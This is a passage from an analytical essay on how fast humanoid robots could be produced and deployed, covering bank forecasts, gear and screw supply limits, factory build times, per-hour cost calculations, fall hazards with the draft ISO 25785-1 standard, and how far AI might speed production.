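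Banks also earn fees when companies sell shares to the public. Unitree planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan in its listing, but by August it expected about 6.1 billion (roughly $890 million), according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Digital Today quotes Zhong, the Morgan Stanley analyst, as saying a wave of such listings "will lift market interest in robot stocks".

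These interests don't prove that the forecasts are too high. Morgan Stanley's first two forecasts for 2026 were too low, which would be surprising from a bank trying only to excite its clients. The figures for 2030 deserve more suspicion because nobody can check them for years.

A correct sales forecast still wouldn't show that the robots are general-purpose. Du and Isayama predicted 1.4 million shipments in 2035 but wrote that it was "still a question" whether a general-purpose robot could handle household work. Morgan Stanley expects about 90% of humanoids to be doing simple, repetitive and structured work even in 2050. Sales can also rise before the robots are useful. Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* attributes current demand to small deployments, subsidies and partnerships. In late November 2026, Morgan Stanley warned that development spending can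 generate hardware orders well before wide commercial use, according to Mint's *Chinas humanoid robot investment set to accelerate*. The bank expects only small-scale use in selected tasks in 2027.

### Gears, screws and hands

In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, forecaster Yann Rivière points out that eliminating 7 million jobs takes "a lot of robots". He and Denain tried to find out which part would run out first if companies suddenly wanted to build that many.

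Their answer is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid in their model has six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind each year and 2 million of the second, so both set the same limit:

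3,000,000 / 6 = 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

That is about 30 times the number built in 2025, but building that many would leave no reducers for other machines. The 446,000 Chinese humanoids that Morgan Stanley forecasts would need nearly 90% of today's world supply of reducers.

Reducer makers can expand, since the parts don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of computer chips. Denain and Rivière think output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which would support 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. So reducer supply probably wouldn't prevent companies from making a million humanoids in 2029, unless other industries needed most of the reducers.

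Some designs also use planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. In 2024, Du and Isayama reported that each screw took an hour or more to make, so one machine running day and night would produce fewer than 9,000 a year. Chinese suppliers bought most of their grinding machines from Japan and Europe, where some governments restrict such exports. In November 2026, Morgan Stanley still listed precision machining, equipment and skilled labour among the industry's difficulties.

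Hands could make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, the units that move its joints, in each hand. Denain and Rivière estimate that if most companies copied this, each humanoid could need at least three times as many reducers, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of the tiny ones that fingers require. One Chinese company, LinkerBot, makes over 80% of the world's advanced robot hands, according to Ekonomim's Turkish report *Robot üretiminin yüzde 97’si tek bir ülkeden çıktı*. Simple grippers avoid the problem and are good enough for warehouses. Rapidly increasing production would therefore be easiest for robots with grippers, which can do the least in a kitchen.

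The supply of magnets for the motors is harder to assess. Maliarenko reports that Jonas expects demand for rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets, to grow with the number of robots. Musk says China's export controls have already delayed Optimus a little. Ekonomim reports that Optimus would cost nearly three times as much without Chinese parts. South Korea may become an alternative supplier. Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026) forecasts that Korean supply chains will support about 74,000 humanoids by 2030.

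### Factories

Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in eight months, from breaking ground to the first trial cars. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory would realistically take at least six to nine months in China, and two years or more in the West. Converting a Western car plant could take six to ten months. From the plans for one American humanoid factory, they estimate that each square foot of floor can produce about 0.09 robots a year. Floor space therefore isn't much of an obstacle to making a million humanoids a year, which would need about 11 million square feet, or roughly two factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

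According to J.P. Morgan, most US makers other than Tesla have announced plans to build 10,000 to 30,000 humanoids a year each. At that rate, the four leading makers the bank names would together build 40,000 to 120,000 a year. For output to reach the bank's forecast of 300,000 to 400,000 in 2030, Tesla would have to build at least 180,000, unless the others raised their targets or new companies joined them. Tesla's record on Optimus dates makes it risky to assume that it will build that many.

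The forecast also requires American production to grow at least 3.3-fold every year to reach 300,000 humanoids in 2030. This assumes that all makers outside China, which together shipped between 600 and 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026, depending on who counted, ship twice that over the full year. Including the robots that Tesla keeps for its own factories would lower the required growth rate somewhat.

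Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Governments have sped up production dramatically in wartime. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. But even with unlimited money, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts. Denain and Rivière think companies could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly be making 5 million to 10 million. Robots could therefore be widely used before 2030 only if the breakthrough came by about the end of 2027.

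### Converting the car industry

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its economic effects, is more optimistic about what factories could do. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from the world's 90 million new cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so if carmakers could turn half of that capacity over to robots, they would build

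0.5 × 135 billion / 80 ≈ 840 million a year.

He rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take under five years. He calculates that if factories can't be converted, output would have to double every year for 17 years to grow from 10,000 to a billion.

Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. For example, a car plant's capacity to press steel doesn't enable it to make reducers. One reader objected to Todd's method, arguing that cars are fairly simple and tolerate errors, while a robot full of small, precise joints is more like a surgical robot, which people still assemble largely by hand. The reader expected scaling to take 20 years. The objection to the method is sound, but 20 years seems too pessimistic now that companies build humanoids by the ten thousand.

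Todd's price forecast depends on a learning curve, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage whenever production doubles. He uses 20%, the figure for solar power, so costs halve after about three doublings and fall to about a tenth after ten (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, cites historical data showing that hardware industries halved their costs after only 1 to 2.5 doublings. Bank of America is much more cautious and expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to just under $17,000 in 2030, while shipments double about six times.

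Prices have already fallen faster than Todd expected. He put the cost of a humanoid at $100,000. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) reports that Unitree sells its robots for about $25,000 on average with a gross margin of roughly 60%, so each one costs around $10,000 to make. However, many of Unitree's robots are small and have simple hands or none.

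### What a robot costs per hour

A robot's hourly cost is

C = P / (L × H) + M / H + E + K + f × w,

where *P* is the price, *L* the life in years, *H* the hours it works each year, *M* the yearly upkeep, *E* electricity and *K* computing. The last term is supervision, with *f* as the share of the time that a person is helping and *w* as that person's hourly pay.

The table shows this calculation for three robots. The first uses Todd's assumptions about a future robot that costs $10,000 and works day and night for three years. The other two are current humanoids, a $30,000 one that works two shifts in a factory and a $20,000 one in a home. Both last five years, as Du and Isayama assume, and need a $20-an-hour operator 10% of the time. Annual upkeep is a third of the price for the factory robot, which is Todd's figure, and a tenth for the home robot. Todd thought computing might cost $10 an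 hour at first and fall by two-thirds each year, so the $1 an hour used here allows for about two years of that decline.

| Cost per hour | Todd's future robot | Factory humanoid | Home humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked a year | 8,760 | 4,000 | 3,650 |
| Purchase | $0.38 | $1.50 | $1.10 |
| Upkeep | $0.38 | $2.48 | $0.55 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Computing | Almost nothing | $1.00 | $1.00 |
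| Supervision | None | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $0.79 | $7.01 | $4.68 |
| Speed compared with a person | The same | Half | A fifth |
| Cost of one person-hour of work | $0.79 | About $14 | About $23 |

At $14 an hour, the factory humanoid is cheaper than a worker who earns $20. This fits J.P. Morgan's view that costs are close to those of human labour. But the $10,000 a year that Jonas uses for an average worker worldwide is only about $5 an hour, and the robot costs nearly three times that. The calculation also leaves out the cost of mistakes and of setting up the robot for each job. AgiBot's engineers took four months to set up the first workstation.

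The robot's speed affects the $14 cost more than its price does. Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley's 'Humanoid 100' list* reports that Morgan Stanley expects selling prices to fall by 8% a year, which would bring a $30,000 robot to about $23,000 in 2029 and lower the cost by less than $2. If the robot became as fast as a person, the cost would halve.

Supervision is the biggest expense for a home robot. The robot in the table takes ten hours a day to do two hours of housework, so an operator who helps for a tenth of that time works for an hour a day. If the robot needed help only 0.2% of the time, as Sunday's laundry robot does, the cost of an hour's housework would drop from $23 to under $14. Using a general language model could raise the cost again, since the best one in Playground's data used $115 of computing in half an hour to complete one hard task.

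The consultancy Bain, in a brief with funding figures up to 2024, expected robots to compete with human labour on cost within five years, but thought it was too soon for most companies to spend heavily. Forecasters on Metaculus's page about labourers and movers disagree. One, Nathan Metzger, considers it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse workers before 2030. Another, Ľuboš Saloky, calls humanoids experimental because they are slow, costly and clumsy. The table suggests that, for a warehouse that pays American wages, robots must become faster and more reliable for Metzger's forecast to come true, but need not become much cheaper.

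### Why a robot that loses power falls

Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safer, but the same isn't true of a walking humanoid. A humanoid is top-heavy and stands on two small feet, so its motors have to make constant small corrections to keep its weight above them. If the motors stop, the knees and ankles give way. Pressing an emergency stop can therefore make a robot that was only blocking the way fall on somebody.

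If an 80 kg humanoid falls over and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 630 joules (80 × 9.8 × 0.8), roughly the same as a 20 kg sack falling from a little over three metres. For robots of the same proportions, this energy rises with the fourth power of height, because weight rises with the cube of height and the distance fallen rises in proportion to height. A robot 1.7 metres tall therefore falls with almost three times the energy of one that is 1.3 metres tall.

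Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to be near people until at least 2036 unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. He sells wheeled robots, but physics supports his prediction. Developers could make humanoids lighter or program them to sit down when their batteries run low, but neither would help much if a full-size robot suddenly lost power beside a child.

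A wide, wheeled base, which Sunday's Memo already has, avoids most of the danger but can't climb ordinary stairs. Manifold's household robot has to work on several storeys, so its makers would need either safe legs or another way to get it upstairs.

Existing safety rules for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover machines that must balance actively, according to a proposal to the standards body ISO, reproduced in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*. A working group is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025), and ISO has since sent a committee draft out for comment. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the group, describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025. If the group keeps to it, the standard will be ready in mid-2028,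 about 18 months before the end of 2029.

Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that keep the public out. ISO excludes homes from the draft and points to an older standard, ISO 13482, for robots there. It also plans a second part on how companies should install balancing robots for particular jobs. Companies can sell humanoids before either part is finished, as 1X does. But without a finished standard, a factory manager who wants humanoids to work beside people without fences will find it harder to show that this is safe, and insurers may be reluctant to cover it.

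### Whether AI could speed everything up

Todd argues that production could grow faster than all of these estimates suggest. If AI becomes good enough to run robots, similar systems will probably be good at designing parts and managing construction, and the first capable humanoids could help build more factories around the clock. He guesses that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could scale up production two to ten times faster than companies have in the past, which would shorten his 17 years of doubling to between 1.7 and 8.5 years.

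One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* went further, expecting a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Another reader, who broadly agreed with Forethought's essay, took it to forecast events moving perhaps two to four times more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then industry. Even among people who take rapid acceleration seriously, the estimates differ by several years.

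The main reply is that AI speeds up some steps much more than others. Suppose that it takes 36 months to bring a better robot to market, 18 for software and design and 18 for building factories and testing. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the total is

18 / 10 + 18 = 19.8 months.

In this invented example, making research ten times faster makes the whole project less than twice as fast, and even if AI did the research instantly, the project would still take 18 months. Real physical steps are long too. A robot hand that has to last five years needs lengthy wear tests, even if engineers speed them up by working it harder than an owner would. Robots helping to build robots won't make much difference at first either. Denain and Rivière leave this effect out of their model because it would matter only after companies had deployed large numbers of capable machines.

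AI could also shorten the physical steps, for example with simulations good enough to replace some of the trials, or a design that needs fewer reducers. Makers can update the software on robots they have already sold, so a late surprise in what robots can do is more likely than one in how many there are. New hardware would take longer because it has to be manufactured. If an AI designed a much better hand in January 2029, a new factory in China might be making it by the autumn, but a new one in Europe or the US probably wouldn't open before 2031.
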